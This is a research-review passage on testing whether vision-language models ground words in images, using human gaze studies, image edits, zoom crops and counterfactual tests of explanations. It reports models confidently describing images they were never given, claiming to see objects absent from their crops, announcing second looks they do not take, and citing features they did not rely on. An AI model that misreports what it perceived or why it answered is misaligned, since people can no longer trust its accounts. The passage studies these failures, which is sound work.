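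Speakers used more passives when the cue marked the character being acted on, and the longer cue had a stronger effect. An earlier experiment by the same researchers had found that a preview changed the choice of sentence no more than a simple pointer did. In the new experiment, speakers started talking sooner after a 700 ms preview than after a dot shown for the same time. Myachykov and colleagues conclude that attention influences which sentence people choose, while easier access to information about a character helps them start saying it. They excluded trials in which speakers did not look at the cue (3% with the long cue and 8% with the short one), which is probably too few to have produced the result.

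The effect does not appear in every study. Esaulova and colleagues showed 44 German speakers a small circle for 60 ms in the place where the character or object being acted on would appear. People looked more at the cued character or object, but the cue did not significantly change their sentences. They did use more passives when the thing being acted on was a person rather than an object, and when it was on the left.

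Esaulova and colleagues made a weaker comparison, between a cue and no cue, whereas Gleitman and colleagues drew attention to one character or the other. In *Visual attention affects children's production of noun phrases but not transitive sentences* (Dolscheid and Penke, 2024), a cue affected how children aged four and five named pairs of things, but not how they described events. Cues do seem to influence how English-speaking adults describe events, but the size of the effect depends on the speakers, the language or the design.

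None of these experiments tested whether the word "dog" depended on the dog in the picture. The dog was there whichever character the cue favoured, and both "The man chases the dog" and "The dog flees from the man" are true of the scene. The cue changed the sentence's construction but not what it referred to. Similarly, if researchers redirect a model's attention and its caption changes, this shows that attention affects the caption, but not that the model got "green" from the bananas.

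### What a look is evidence of

Psychologists disagree about which linking hypothesis is right. Allopenna and colleagues predicted looks from how likely each object was to be the target. They took that likelihood from TRACE, which models the sounds of words but not their meanings. "Trumpet" sounds nothing like "piano", so when someone hears "piano", their formula would predict no more looks to a trumpet than to an unrelated object.

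Huettig and Altmann explain looks to the trumpet differently. They propose that people hold a mental representation of each object in the scene, and that a word draws the eyes to an object when the word's meaning overlaps with that representation. On this account, a listener can look at the trumpet without thinking that the speaker means it.

James Magnuson's 2019 review, *Fixations in the visual world paradigm*, examines why people look where and when they do in these experiments. Fixations depend on much besides language, including the task and the appearance of the objects, so the proportion of looks to an object does not directly measure the strength of any one mental process.

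In *Seeing is believing*, Degen, Kursat and Leigh (2021) argued that psychologists often fail to state or justify the assumption they use to interpret where people look. They tested the explicit assumption that the proportion of looks to an object reflects how strongly listeners believe the speaker means it. They asked people to choose the intended object at successive points in a sentence, then compared these choices with where listeners looked while hearing the same kind of sentence. The results supported the assumption.

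Listeners in their test had to identify one object. Huettig and Altmann's listeners had nothing to identify, and some scenes contained no piano. They presumably knew that "piano" does not mean "trumpet", but they looked at the trumpet anyway. Both hypotheses may be right, each for a different kind of task. If so, researchers cannot interpret a curve of looks without knowing what the listeners were trying to do.

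Comparing a model with human gaze requires a further assumption about the model. In *Off-the-Shelf Language-Vision Encoders Predict Human Gaze Preferences in Visual World Experiments*, Shankar, von der Malsburg and Padó (2026) use CLIP, the network that Sepuri and colleagues used to compare pictures. They score how much each pairing of a word with an image patch contributes to the match between sentence and picture. They explicitly assume that people's gaze preferences reflect how they process the words, and that CLIP gives high scores to the objects relevant to the words. Even if the scores match where people look, the match may not be due to reference. A trumpet could attract both looks and high scores for "piano" just because the two instruments are related.

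### Three tests for models

The human experiments suggest how to turn timing, specificity and counterfactual dependence into tests for a model. The tests compare an evidence region, the part of the image that makes the word right or wrong, with a control region, a matched part that does not. For "green" in a caption about a cat on a banana tree, the bananas are the evidence region. The leaves are a good control because they could have prompted the same word.

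| Standard | What to measure | Control | Result that counts against grounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | How far the probability of "green" falls when information from the bananas cannot reach chosen layers and positions before the word | The same block applied to the leaves | The probability stays the same even when the block covers every image token at every position up to the word |
| Specificity | How strongly "green" is linked to the bananas | The link between "green" and the leaves, and the links between another word and both regions | "Green" has as strong a link to the leaves, or the bananas have as strong a link to unrelated words |
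| Counterfactual dependence | How far the odds of "green" against "yellow" change when only the bananas change colour | The same change of colour in the leaves, and an edit to the bananas that keeps them green | The odds stay the same, or change as much after a control edit |

Timing is the part of the human gaze test that needs the most adapting for models. A person has to start looking early enough for the look to affect the word, and researchers can check this in milliseconds. In a vision-language model, the image usually comes before every word, even words that don't depend on it, so researchers have to establish whether information from the evidence region could have reached the word.

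A route runs through layers and positions. Within a position, a layer can affect only the layers above it. Attention passes information only forwards, so the bananas can affect "green" only through the position that outputs the word or earlier ones, such as those of the question. Anything at later positions, including any explanation the model writes afterwards, comes too late to affect the word, like the speakers' looks back at an object they had already named. A measure averaged over the whole caption has the same fault as a speaker's total looking time, because it mixes what came before the word with what came after.

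Shankar and colleagues also replace milliseconds with word positions. To see which object CLIP favours after "The boy will eat", they add up the scores for those words and leave out "the cake". They process the complete sentence only once, relying on CLIP's text encoder to keep "cake" out of the vector for "eat", since each word can attend only to itself and earlier words. But the scores divide up the match between the picture and the whole sentence, so the score for "eat" may still depend on "cake". Running the model separately on each unfinished sentence would test timing more strictly.

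A block may have no effect even when the model's word depends on the image. If the block covers only the position that outputs "green", the information may already have reached the question's positions. If it covers only the bananas' image tokens, neighbouring tokens may still hold information about the bananas, because the encoder mixes the patches. For this reason, a negative result counts in the table only if every image token is blocked. Earlier words such as "unripe" can also convey the colour, so researchers should choose a caption whose earlier words do not reveal it, or have the model generate the caption again with the block in place.

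For specificity, the trumpet shows why the control region should be a real competitor. "Green" could easily have a stronger link to the bananas than to a patch of sky, but that would not rule out the leaves. A second control deals with regions that attract attention whatever the word is, as the cake did after "move". If s(word, region) is the strength of a link by some measure, and the regions are of equal size, the quantity of interest is:

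specificity = [s(green, bananas) − s(green, leaves)] − [s(cat, bananas) − s(cat, leaves)]

Suppose the links to "green" are 0.40 for the bananas and 0.15 for the leaves, a difference of 0.25. If the links to "cat" are 0.38 and 0.14, a difference of 0.24, the specificity is only 0.01. The 0.25 difference is then not good evidence, because the bananas score highly for both words.

The strengths might come from attention weights or from an attribution map, which scores each region of the image by its supposed contribution to a chosen output word. Specificity may then be low because the measure missed what the model used, just as an eye tracker misses covert attention. Low specificity is evidence that the word isn't grounded only if there is independent evidence that the measure tracks what the model used.

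Counterfactual dependence is the evidence closest to the definition of a grounded word. Researchers should measure it with the odds of "green" against "yellow", because the most likely word can stay the same while its probability changes a lot. The odds also show the direction of the change. An edit that merely confuses the model might make "green" less likely without shifting the odds toward "yellow".

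Suppose a model gives "green" a probability of 0.85 and "yellow" 0.10, which makes the odds 8.5 to 1 for "green". Recolouring the bananas yellow changes the probabilities to 0.80 and 0.14, so the odds are still almost 6 to 1. Recolouring the leaves instead changes them to 0.30 and 0.60, and the odds fall to 1 to 2. The image clearly influenced the model's choice of "green", but most of that influence came from the leaves.

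## Removing or changing the picture

A simple test of whether a word depends on a picture is to change the picture and see whether the word changes. Researchers can do this with any model that accepts images, including commercial ones whose internals they cannot inspect. Removing the whole picture is easy, but it shows little about any single word. Researchers can learn more by editing only the region that should support the word, though this is harder.

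### Answers without a picture

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked models about pictures without sending any. Their test set, Phantom-0, contains 200 questions in 20 categories, such as "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?" The models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, answered as if they had an image instead of pointing out that it was missing, and expressed no doubt, more than 60% of the time on average. Gemini 3 Pro gave the number on a Texas licence plate. Asked what tissue a slide showed, GPT-5 answered kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered heart muscle. Asadi and colleagues call such an invented picture a mirage. The reasoning that models wrote about mirages looked just like reasoning about real pictures, so a model's explanation of its answer needs to be tested separately.

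The mirage rate depends on the prompt's wording. When the researchers added an instruction to base statements on the visual evidence, most models answered confidently 90% to 100% of the time. Benchmark prompts often include such an instruction, which implies that there is an image. GPT-5 graded the replies and counted a reply as a mirage if it neither mentioned a missing image nor showed uncertainty.

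Other groups have found the same behaviour. In *Detect Before You Leap*, Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on questions from ten fields and reported mirage rates between 57.3% and 75.0%. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026), ten models given blank or wrong images answered anyway in 45% to 88% of cases. Further training cut this to between 3% and 18%. The trained models stopped answering when the image was blank, but they still answered for some wrong images of the right kind and declined some questions about valid images. Asadi and colleagues tested models from late 2025, so their exact rates may not hold for newer models.

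A mirage shows that a model failed to notice a missing picture. It doesn't follow that the model ignores the pictures it does receive. To measure how much pictures contribute to test results, Asadi and colleagues ran four models on six standard benchmarks, with and without the images or video frames, and calculated:

mirage score = accuracy without images / accuracy with images × 100%

On average, the models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy without the images. Individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, with the medical ones towards the top. On MMMU-Pro, a set of 1,730 questions from 30 academic subjects, GPT-5.1 answered 76.0% correctly with the images and 47.9% without them, a mirage score of 63%.

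Luck accounts for part of that. The questions have four options, so random guessing would get 25% right. Subtracting 25 points from both figures lowers the score to 45%. On yes/no questions, such as those in the radiology benchmark VQA-RAD, a model that guessed at random whenever the image was missing would have a mirage score of at least 50%.

A model can score well above chance without the pictures and still use every picture when it has them. Suppose a benchmark has 100 photographs of bananas, 80 ripe and 20 green, and asks "What colour are the bananas?" A model that gets the colour from each photograph scores 100%. Without the photographs, it does best by always answering "yellow", which scores 80%. Its mirage score is 80%, although every colour word it produced with the photographs was grounded. Another model might ignore the photographs and score 80% with or without them.

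The high score without images is therefore evidence against the benchmark. The text alone is enough to answer four fifths of the questions, so correct answers to them can't show whether a model used the picture. Asadi and colleagues accept this and state that they do not claim models never use images. *Mirage Probes* (2026), which looks for signs of mirages in a model's internal states, also notes that when the image is present, the output alone is not enough to tell whether the model relied on it.

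Some benchmarks reward guessing. *Evidence-RL* (2026), a paper on training models to rely on the right part of a picture, describes a question about the mass of a cement truck, paired with a blank image. A model that chose "20 tons" got the point, while one that said it could not tell from the image did not.

The strongest evidence against a benchmark came from a text-only model. ReXVQA contains about 696,000 multiple-choice questions about chest X-rays. Asadi and colleagues trained a text-only model with 3 billion parameters on 100,000 of the public questions, with the X-rays removed. On a held-out test set, it did better than all the leading vision-language models in the comparison and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. Its training had shown it how this benchmark's questions and answers go together, an advantage the radiologists presumably lacked. The result shows that many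 answers can be inferred from the wording of the questions, not that the model can do radiology.

Benchmark designers already try to remove questions that models can answer without the picture. They commonly tell a model that the image is missing, ask it to guess, and discard the questions it gets right. When Asadi and colleagues asked GPT-5.1 to guess in this way, it scored lower on all three benchmarks than when they sent the questions without mentioning the missing images. Its score with the instruction to guess was lower in 23 of MMMU-Pro's 30 subjects, higher in 5 and the same in 2. A filter based on guessing will therefore miss some questions that models can answer without the picture.

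Asadi and colleagues suggest that a model answers more cautiously when told to guess, and that it exploits more of the hidden patterns in the questions when it behaves as if it had an image. This is less certain, because they made the comparison with only one model, and the instruction to guess also asked for a reason, which could have affected accuracy by itself.

Their own remedy, B-Clean, runs all the models being compared without the images and discards every question that at least one of them gets right. With three models, this removed 74% to 77% of the questions in each of three benchmarks. On the remaining questions in MicroVQA, a benchmark about microscope images, GPT-5.1's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 15.4%. The ranking of the models changed on two of the three benchmarks.

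B-Clean discards many questions that do need the picture. If three models guess at random among four options, at least one will be right on 58% of the questions. The remaining questions are also unusually hard, because all three models answered them wrong without the picture. That may be why 15.4% is below the 20% expected from random guessing among five options. Asadi and colleagues recommend the cleaned benchmarks only for comparing the models used in the cleaning.

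### When the picture should make no difference

A picture can influence a model's answer to a question that has nothing to do with the picture. In *Real Images, Worse Judgments*, Jiang, Ning and colleagues (2026) asked five open vision-language models to rate about 2,100 English words on how concrete their meanings are, from 1 to 5, and how easily they bring a mental image to mind, from 1 to 7. The models rated the words with no image, a white image, random noise, a photograph retrieved for the word, and one retrieved for a different word. The researchers compared these ratings with published ratings by people.

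The models often gave a word a higher rating when shown a photograph retrieved for it, although the rating is about the word and the photograph should hardly matter. This tended to make ratings more accurate for words like those for everyday objects and less accurate for abstract ones. Qwen2.5-VL's typical error on words that are hard to picture rose from 1.64 points without an image to 2.34 with a photograph, while its error on words that are easy to picture fell from 1.11 to 1.01. In one example, the model rated the concreteness of "nature" at 3 with a white image and 5 with a photograph, while people rate it at 2.92.

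Photographs also influence people's ratings, but less than they influence the models'. Fifty participants rated 500 of the words for mental imagery, half the time next to a white image and otherwise next to a photograph. For words that are hard to picture, the photographs increased people's typical error by 0.19 points, compared with 0.44 to 1.44 for the models. When the photograph was misleading or had no clear connection with the word, people's ratings rose by 0.05 points on average, while the models' rose by 0.30 to 1.65.

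A removal test would count these models as using the picture, since their answers change when it is removed. But a picture of a forest is no reason to give "nature" a concreteness rating of 5, so that rating isn't grounded in the picture. A changed answer shows that the picture influenced the model, but that influence may be a mistake. Telling Qwen2.5-VL that the picture might be irrelevant reduced its errors on words that are hard to picture, but made its concreteness ratings of concrete words less accurate. All five models are small, with 4 to 12 billion parameters, and larger ones may be less affected by irrelevant pictures.

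### Pictures that contradict expectation

A more demanding test gives the model a picture in which the usual answer is wrong. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to add a leg to pictures of 91 animals, producing three-legged birds and five-legged mammals. They asked five leading models of the time, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, how many legs each animal had. The models were right 2.12% of the time. The full test set, VLMBias, also includes altered logos, flags, chess pieces, game boards and optical illusions, and grids in which one cell breaks the pattern. Average accuracy across all seven kinds of picture was 17.05%. The same models correctly answered every question about unaltered pictures.

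Models often miscount, so a wrong number alone does not show that prior knowledge caused the error. Which wrong number the model gives is more informative. On the altered pictures, 75.7% of all answers were the ones Vo and colleagues had predicted from prior knowledge or the surrounding pattern, such as four legs for a mammal. A model that had simply miscounted would sometimes have answered three or six.

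Newer models do better. Lan, Sun and colleagues (2026) report in *SABRE* that Gemini 3.5 Flash scores 60.3% on VLMBias. This figure includes yes/no questions, such as whether the animal pictured has four legs, so it isn't strictly comparable with 17.05%. But the 2025 models answered only 25.11% of the yes/no questions about altered pictures correctly, so the mix of questions cannot explain most of the improvement.

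The problem persists in models from 2026. *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) used 554 pairs of pictures that differ only in the number of some part, such as a rabbit with two ears and the same rabbit with four. Sixteen models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, chose the right count from four options for 91.6% of the ordinary pictures and 49.5% of the altered ones. In 77% of their errors on altered pictures, they chose the usual count. Sonnet 5 was the most accurate model on ordinary pictures, at 96.9%, but scored 47.5% on altered ones. Success on ordinary pictures is therefore weak evidence that a model counted.

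Models overlooked missing parts more often than extra ones. They gave the usual count for about two thirds of the pictures with a part removed, and for 22% to 36% of those with a part added. People scored 97.5% on the altered pictures, but that score uses the majority answer of 25 people per picture, and one person would probably do slightly worse. The models answered without step-by-step reasoning. When Alzahrani and colleagues turned it on for four of them, accuracy on the altered pictures rose by only 3.8 points on average.

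The usual count sometimes comes from recognising the subject in the picture rather than from the language prior. Alzahrani and colleagues replaced the subject's name in the question with a general word, such as "animal" for "parrot", and accuracy hardly changed. Since the text no longer identified the animal, the model must have recognised it in the picture and answered with the number that usually goes with it.

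If a model answers "four" when asked how many legs a five-legged dog has, its answer depends on the kind of animal in the picture, since a hen would probably have led to "two", but not on the legs shown. A removal test is unlikely to detect this error. Removing the picture also removes the information that the animal is a dog, so the answer might well change, and the change would look like evidence of grounding.

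Lan and colleagues also built a harder test, with scenes such as a laboratory that has a toaster where the microscope should be. Six models scored between 17.8% and 31.3%. These scores overstate how often models fail in general, because the researchers kept only items that Gemini 3.5 Flash had got wrong. In two of the four categories, a model also had to answer four related questions correctly to get credit for a case. Questions in another category are about things the picture cannot show, such as the contents of a closed box, and "unknown" is one of the four options. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose "unknown" 58% of the time and Gemini 3.5 Flash 11%.

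### Neutralising one region

When a model correctly calls green bananas "green", the researcher still needs to know which part of the picture the word depends on. *Evidence-RL* describes a test for this that compares the evidence region with control regions in the same picture. The method neutralises a region by replacing its image tokens with the average of neighbouring ones, then measures how far the log probability of the model's answer falls:

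s(region) = log p(answer | picture, question) − log p(answer | picture with the region neutralised, question)

If s is close to zero, the model could have given the same answer without that region. Since any edit might make the answer somewhat less probable, the method repeats the measurement on three control regions of the same size elsewhere in the picture. It then calculates a margin:

margin = tanh[(s(evidence) − mean of s(controls)) / (standard deviation of s(controls) + ε)]

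The tanh function keeps the result between −1 and 1, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. A positive margin means the answer depended more on the evidence region than on the average control region.

Suppose two models caption the photograph of the cat on the banana tree, and both give "green" a probability of 0.80 as the bananas' colour. The table shows invented probabilities of "green" after a researcher neutralises each region, with s in brackets.

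| Region neutralised | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Bananas (evidence region) | 0.20 (1.39) | 0.60 (0.29) |
| Leaves (control) | 0.60 (0.29) | 0.20 (1.39) |
| Cat (control) | 0.76 (0.05) | 0.76 (0.05) |
| Sky (control) | 0.72 (0.11) | 0.72 (0.11) |

For Model A, s averages 0.15 across the controls, far below the 1.39 for the bananas, and the margin is almost exactly 1. For Model B, s averages 0.51 across the controls, above the 0.29 for the bananas, and the margin is about −0.35. Both models produced the right word, but Model B relied mostly on the leaves to produce it.

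A different choice of controls could hide this. *Evidence-RL* places its control regions at random, so they might miss the leaves. If the tree trunk replaces the leaves as a control and has an s of 0.08, Model B's controls average 0.08 and hardly differ from one another. The 0.29 for the bananas then looks large by comparison, and the margin is again almost 1. Random controls can rule out the possibility that any edit of that size would have had the same effect, but they can rule out a competitor such as the leaves only if they happen to include it.

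In experiments on photographs, the evidence regions were objects that people had already outlined for another dataset. In 63.4% of cases across 500 counting questions, neutralising the object lowered the probability of the answer more than neutralising the controls did. With a blank image in place of the photograph, the figure was 40.4%. In a separate check across seven kinds of question, the figure fell from 63.6% to 48.7% when the researchers used the outline of a random object as the evidence region. The measure therefore responds to what is in the picture and to which region the researcher picks. But 63.4% is not far above the 50% expected by chance, so the test is better suited to comparing models over many questions than to judging a single answer. The outlines may partly explain the low figure, because they mark an object without regard to what the question asks about it.

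A large drop does not show that the colour of the bananas mattered, because neutralising them also removes their shape. "Green" might become less probable only because the model no longer detects any fruit to describe. Repainting the bananas yellow tests the colour word more directly. A small drop can be misleading too. If the tree has two bunches of green bananas and the researcher neutralises one, the other may keep "green" just as probable.

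Replacing image tokens requires access to the model's internals, which outside researchers rarely have for commercial systems. The researchers also tried editing the pixels, using two other open models and 50 questions of each kind. On counting questions, editing the evidence region had the larger effect in 68% of cases for one model and 78% for the other. Pixel editing requires only the edited pictures and the probability of the answer. If the system does not report that probability, a researcher can estimate it by asking the same question many times.

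### Side effects of the edit

All these tests assume that the edit changes only what the researcher meant to change. But even a picture with nothing in it can affect the answer. In the study by Jiang and colleagues, the model InternVL3 rated how concrete words are, with a typical error of 0.88 points with no image, 1.00 with a white image and 1.70 with random noise, although neither image contained any information about the word. If a researcher replaces a photograph with noise and the answer changes, the noise may have caused the change, rather than the loss of the photograph.

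The same problem affects single regions. *Evidence-RL* treats an image token as the sum of two parts, one that fits the surroundings and one that carries the evidence. Ideally, the edit would remove only the evidence. Setting the token to zero removes both parts, and random noise replaces both with something arbitrary. Replacing the token with the average of its neighbours roughly preserves the part that fits the surroundings. Averaging was slightly better than the other two methods at separating evidence regions from others, scoring 0.669, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Zeros scored 0.641 and noise 0.629. However, averaging leaves some of the evidence in place, because the neighbouring tokens hold some of it too.

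Edits outside the evidence region can be just as hard to interpret. When Vo and colleagues removed the backgrounds from their altered pictures, average accuracy rose from 17.05% to 38.14%, and they conclude that the background prompts models to give the usual answer. Alzahrani and colleagues blurred everything except the parts to be counted, and accuracy rose by 4.3 points, which they attribute to the subject being harder to recognise. Both explanations are plausible, but these edits also make the relevant parts stand out, which could help a model count them whether or not it recognises the subject.

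Image generators also make errors. Vo and colleagues prompted one for an Audi with five rings in its logo and often got the usual four, so a generator can have the same bias as the models being tested. If nobody notices the error, a model that correctly answers "four" will be marked wrong. The risk is greater when researchers keep only the pictures that a model gets wrong, as Lan and colleagues did, because this selects for faulty pictures as well as faulty answers. People therefore checked every picture that Lan and colleagues kept and repaired some of them.

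Lan and colleagues also tested whether models fail because generated scenes look unnatural. They changed the number of parts on objects in 20 real photographs, and Gemini 3.5 Flash counted correctly in 6 of them (30%), compared with 26% for the generated scenes. With only 20 photographs, the true rate could be from about 12% to 54%. The changed parts were made with an image editor, so this comparison cannot rule out that traces of the editing confused the model.

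A sham edit, such as repainting green bananas in the same green, can show whether the editing itself affects the model's choice of words. If the sham edit changes the odds of "green" against "yellow", only the additional change after painting the bananas yellow counts as evidence that the word depends on their colour.

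## Pointing, zooming and explaining: the model's own account

A researcher can also ask the model which part of a picture matters, instead of editing the picture. Many vision-language models can draw a box around "the green bananas", some can enlarge part of a photograph before answering, and nearly all will explain an answer on request. These signals are easy to collect, and most are available even from commercial models whose internals are hidden. But models that describe pictures they were never given also explain those descriptions fluently, so a researcher has to test the signals before relying on them.

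### Boxes and points

A model usually draws a box by writing the coordinates of two opposite corners, and marks a point by writing one pair of coordinates. Researchers compare the box with one that a person drew:

overlap = area inside both boxes / area inside at least one box

Suppose both boxes measure 100 by 100 pixels, but the model's is 50 pixels too far to the right. They share 5,000 pixels and together cover 15,000, so the overlap is 0.33. Many tests require at least 0.5.

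A good box shows that the model can find the thing a phrase describes, but not that the word "green" came from the bananas. The box can only have influenced the word if the model drew it first. To test whether an earlier box did influence it, a researcher would have to replace the box's coordinates with, for example, those of the leaves and see whether the colour word changes.

Pointing and naming are separate acts for people too. Someone can point at an axe and call it a hammer, much as the speakers in Griffin's study looked at objects they misnamed. The gesture is still useful because it shows the listener which object the speaker means. If a model's caption includes "yellow bananas" but its box surrounds the lemons, the box is a good clue to what went wrong.

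Some tests check only whether a model picked out the right location. *CodeV* (2025), which introduced a zooming model of the same name, looked at the regions the model had enlarged before giving a correct answer. An example counted as faithful if GPT-4o found the object in question in at least one of those regions. Passing this test shows that the model enlarged the right place, but not that it used what was there.

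### Zooming in

Systems often shrink a large photograph before encoding it, so small objects lose detail. A zooming model can write a request for part of the original. Software crops and enlarges that region, then adds its image tokens to the sequence, and the model continues from there. Requesting a crop is the nearest thing a model has to a glance, because the model selects one region at a known point before the answer. But the tokens for the whole picture stay in the sequence, so the model can request a crop and then answer without using it.

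In *Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models respond to what a crop contains. They used V\*, a set of questions about small details in high-resolution photographs. They replaced each model's first crop with one that either showed the target or missed it, then read what the model wrote next. When the crop missed the target, DeepEyes still claimed to see it 98.8% of the time, and PixelReasoner did so 56.9% of the time. CodeV made this mistake only 0.7% of the time, but when the crop did show the target, it denied seeing it 87.9% of the time. CodeV's training had rewarded it for enlarging the right region, which evidently did not teach it to recognise what was there.

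A false remark about a crop doesn't prove that the crop had no effect on the answer. In *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use*, Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026) measured how crops affect answers. They ran six open models and replaced every crop a model requested with a crop of the same shape from a random place in the same picture. The table gives accuracy on V\* and the share of runs in which the random crops led the model to use up its allowed requests.

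| Model | No zooming | Requested crops | Random crops | Reached the request limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 83.3% | 83.3% | 83.8% | 0% |
| Thyme | 80.2% | 83.2% | 82.2% | 0% |
| Pixel Reasoner | 81.2% | 84.8% | 82.7% | 0% |
| Mini-o3 | 82.3% | 87.8% | 23.6% | 84.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 82.0% | 86.4% | 38.2% | 50.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 84.2% | 91.1% | 30.4% | 59.2% |

DeepEyes answered equally well whatever the crops showed, so the crops are not evidence of what its answers depended on. The answers may still have depended on the photograph, since the model had all of it throughout.

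The large drops for the last three models are harder to interpret. Mini-o3 scored 82.3% without any zooming, so the loss of useful detail cannot explain a fall to 23.6%. These models often wrote in their reasoning that the crop was not the one they had requested, then kept requesting more until they reached the limit. When Wang and colleagues forced an answer at that point, accuracy partly recovered but stayed well below normal. The models were clearly responding to the crops, but the size of the drop reflects both the value of the right crop and the disruption caused by wrong ones.

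A finer test avoids most of this problem by changing one crop and keeping everything before it the same. Wang and colleagues took the probability of the correct option minus that of the strongest wrong one, and calculated for each request:

gain = difference with the requested crop − difference with a random crop

After DeepEyes requested a crop, the difference rose by an average of 0.412 with the requested crop and 0.359 with a random one, so most of the rise did not depend on what the crop showed. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the figures were 0.200 and 0.001, so nearly all of the rise depended on the crop's content.

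Even Qwen3-VL-8B made 64% of its zoom requests when the difference already exceeded 0.95. The crops from those requests had almost no effect, while the others produced an average gain of 0.55. The unnecessary requests resemble the late looks of speakers who had already named an object. A model can therefore zoom in on the right place before answering without the zoom influencing its answer.

Training may explain why some models ignore their crops. When Zhao and colleagues repeated DeepEyes's training, its accuracy without zooming rose from 71.9% to 83.3%, but the rate at which it falsely reported seeing the target also rose, from 51.7% to 100%. They suggest that the training rewarded the model for correctly answering questions it could answer without zooming, which gave it no incentive to use the crop. They then trained a new model on questions that it answered better when given the right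 crop. The new model correctly recognised whether the target was present for 94.5% of the substituted crops.

Their further comparisons give this explanation only modest support. The figure was still 91.9% without that selection of questions and the reward that went with it. An initial round of training on 1,000 worked examples, some of which showed how to recover from a crop that missed the target, seems to have contributed most, since the figure fell to 51.9% without it.

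### Announcing a second look

While reasoning, models often write sentences such as "Wait, let me check the image again", without requesting a crop. Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?*, tested whether writing such a sentence leads a model to check the image. They made 800 pairs of similar pictures, where the same question has a different answer for each picture in a pair. After a model had reasoned about one picture, the researchers added the sentence, swapped in the other picture and let the model continue.

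The largest model tested, the reasoning version of Qwen3-VL-235B, answered 88.8% of the questions correctly when given only the second picture, and 34.1% after a swap. The version without extended reasoning fell less, from 81.1% to 61.3%. Swapping the picture at a point where the model had written such a sentence by itself gave similar results. But the reasoning version scored 85.4% when told in a user message to look again, even though its earlier reasoning was still in the sequence.

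So the sentence is poor evidence that a check took place. The experiment is less informative about the original reasoning. Pictures don't normally change halfway through an answer, and a model that has already written down the relevant details may not need the picture again, as Osaka and colleagues found with counting. Its answer may therefore be grounded in its first look at the picture even if it never looked again.

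### Testing an explanation by editing the picture

An explanation names features that a researcher can change. Ding, Vasa and Ramadwar (2025), in *Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing for Faithfulness in Vision-Language Model Explanations*, turned this into an automatic test with four steps:

1. The model answers a question about a picture, then explains its answer in the same conversation.
2. A language model lists the visual concepts that the explanation cites.
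3. An image editor changes one concept at a time and tries to leave the rest of the picture alone.
4. The model answers and explains again from each edited picture, and a language model judges the results.

The judge gives the new answer 1 if it is consistent with the edit and 0 otherwise, and does the same for the new explanation. The consistency score for k concepts is:

score = (1/k) · Σᵢ answerᵢ · explanationᵢ

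Suppose a model answers that some bananas are unripe, citing their green skins and hard stems. After the editor paints the skins yellow, the model answers "ripe" and cites the yellow skins, which earns 1 × 1. After the editor makes the stems look soft and brown, the model still cites hard stems, which earns 0 regardless of its answer. The overall score is 0.5.

On 120 examples from OK-VQA, a set of questions about photographs that require general knowledge, five models scored between 0.435 (Llama 3.2 Vision 11B) and 0.674 (Gemini 2.5 Flash). The score depends heavily on the judge. Gemini 2.5 Flash's score fell to 0.555 when Qwen3-235B replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro as the model that extracted the concepts and judged the results. That drop is slightly larger than its lead over the next model, so the ranking is uncertain.

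A follow-up, *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (Ding, Ramadwar and colleagues, September 2026), used 300 pairs of pictures and questions, including driving scenes and questions about spatial layout. It also added a check that each edit changed more than 10% of the pixels in the target region and fewer than 30% of those elsewhere. The second limit is loose, since an editor could repaint a fair amount of foliage along with the bananas and still pass.

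Six models scored between 0.44 and 0.60, with Gemini 2.5 Flash again the highest. All of them did worst on spatial questions, where scores ranged from 0.22 to 0.43. The models' answers were usually more consistent with the edit than their explanations were. In one example, a model cited a racket's strings. After the editor replaced them with a solid surface, the model gave the same answer and cited the strings again. Two people agreed with each other on 88 of 100 edits, and the automatic score matched them on 83 of those 88.

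A failure has at least two possible causes. The model may have cited the strings without using them, or it may have used them the first time and then overlooked the edit because rackets normally have strings. In the second case, the original explanation was accurate.

Passing the test is also weak evidence. The follow-up accepts an unchanged answer if other features still support it, which is sensible because a car without headlights is still recognisable by its tyres and windscreen. But suppose a model recognised the car only by its windscreen and cited the headlights. After the editor removes the headlights, the model answers "car" again, cites the tyres, and gets full marks even though its explanation was false. Ding and colleagues accept that a pass shows only that the test found no inconsistency, not that the explanation describes what caused the answer.

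### Explaining before or after the answer

Starting from the explanation leaves out anything that influenced the answer but that the model failed to mention. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026), also from September, works the other way round. An image editor removes an object chosen without reference to the explanation. The researchers then measure how far the probabilities of the possible answers shift:

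shift = ½ · Σ |p(answer | original picture) − p(answer | edited picture)|

Suppose removing a bunch of bananas from a picture lowers the probability of "green" from 0.85 to 0.45, raises that of "yellow" from 0.10 to 0.50, and leaves all others the same. The shift is then 0.40. A model that explains itself well should mention an object more often when removing it causes a large shift. The test score is the correlation between the shift and whether the model mentioned the object in its explanation of either picture.

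The study tested eight open models on about 5,300 pairs of pictures from two datasets. The average correlations on the two datasets were 0.30 and 0.26 when the models explained their answers afterwards, and 0.20 and 0.13 when they reasoned step by step before answering. All eight models had lower correlations with step-by-step reasoning on both datasets. Even the higher averages are low, since a correlation of 0.30 accounts for only about 9% of the variation.

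The later explanations did better even though they came too late to influence the answer. An explanation can accurately describe what caused an answer without being part of the cause, and a model that explains afterwards already has the answer to refer to. Coming before the answer therefore matters less for an explanation than for a zoom, whose value as evidence depends on having affected the answer.

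Some of the difference may be noise. A control tested one model on 500 pictures that had passed through the editor with nothing removed. When the model answered first, these pictures caused an average shift of 0.035, compared with 0.096 for removing an object. When it reasoned first, the figures were 0.079 and 0.138, so more than half of the shift could have come from trivial changes to the picture that led to different reasoning. Shifts unrelated to the object would weaken the correlation even if the reasoning accurately reflected what the model relied on.

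### Which input mattered

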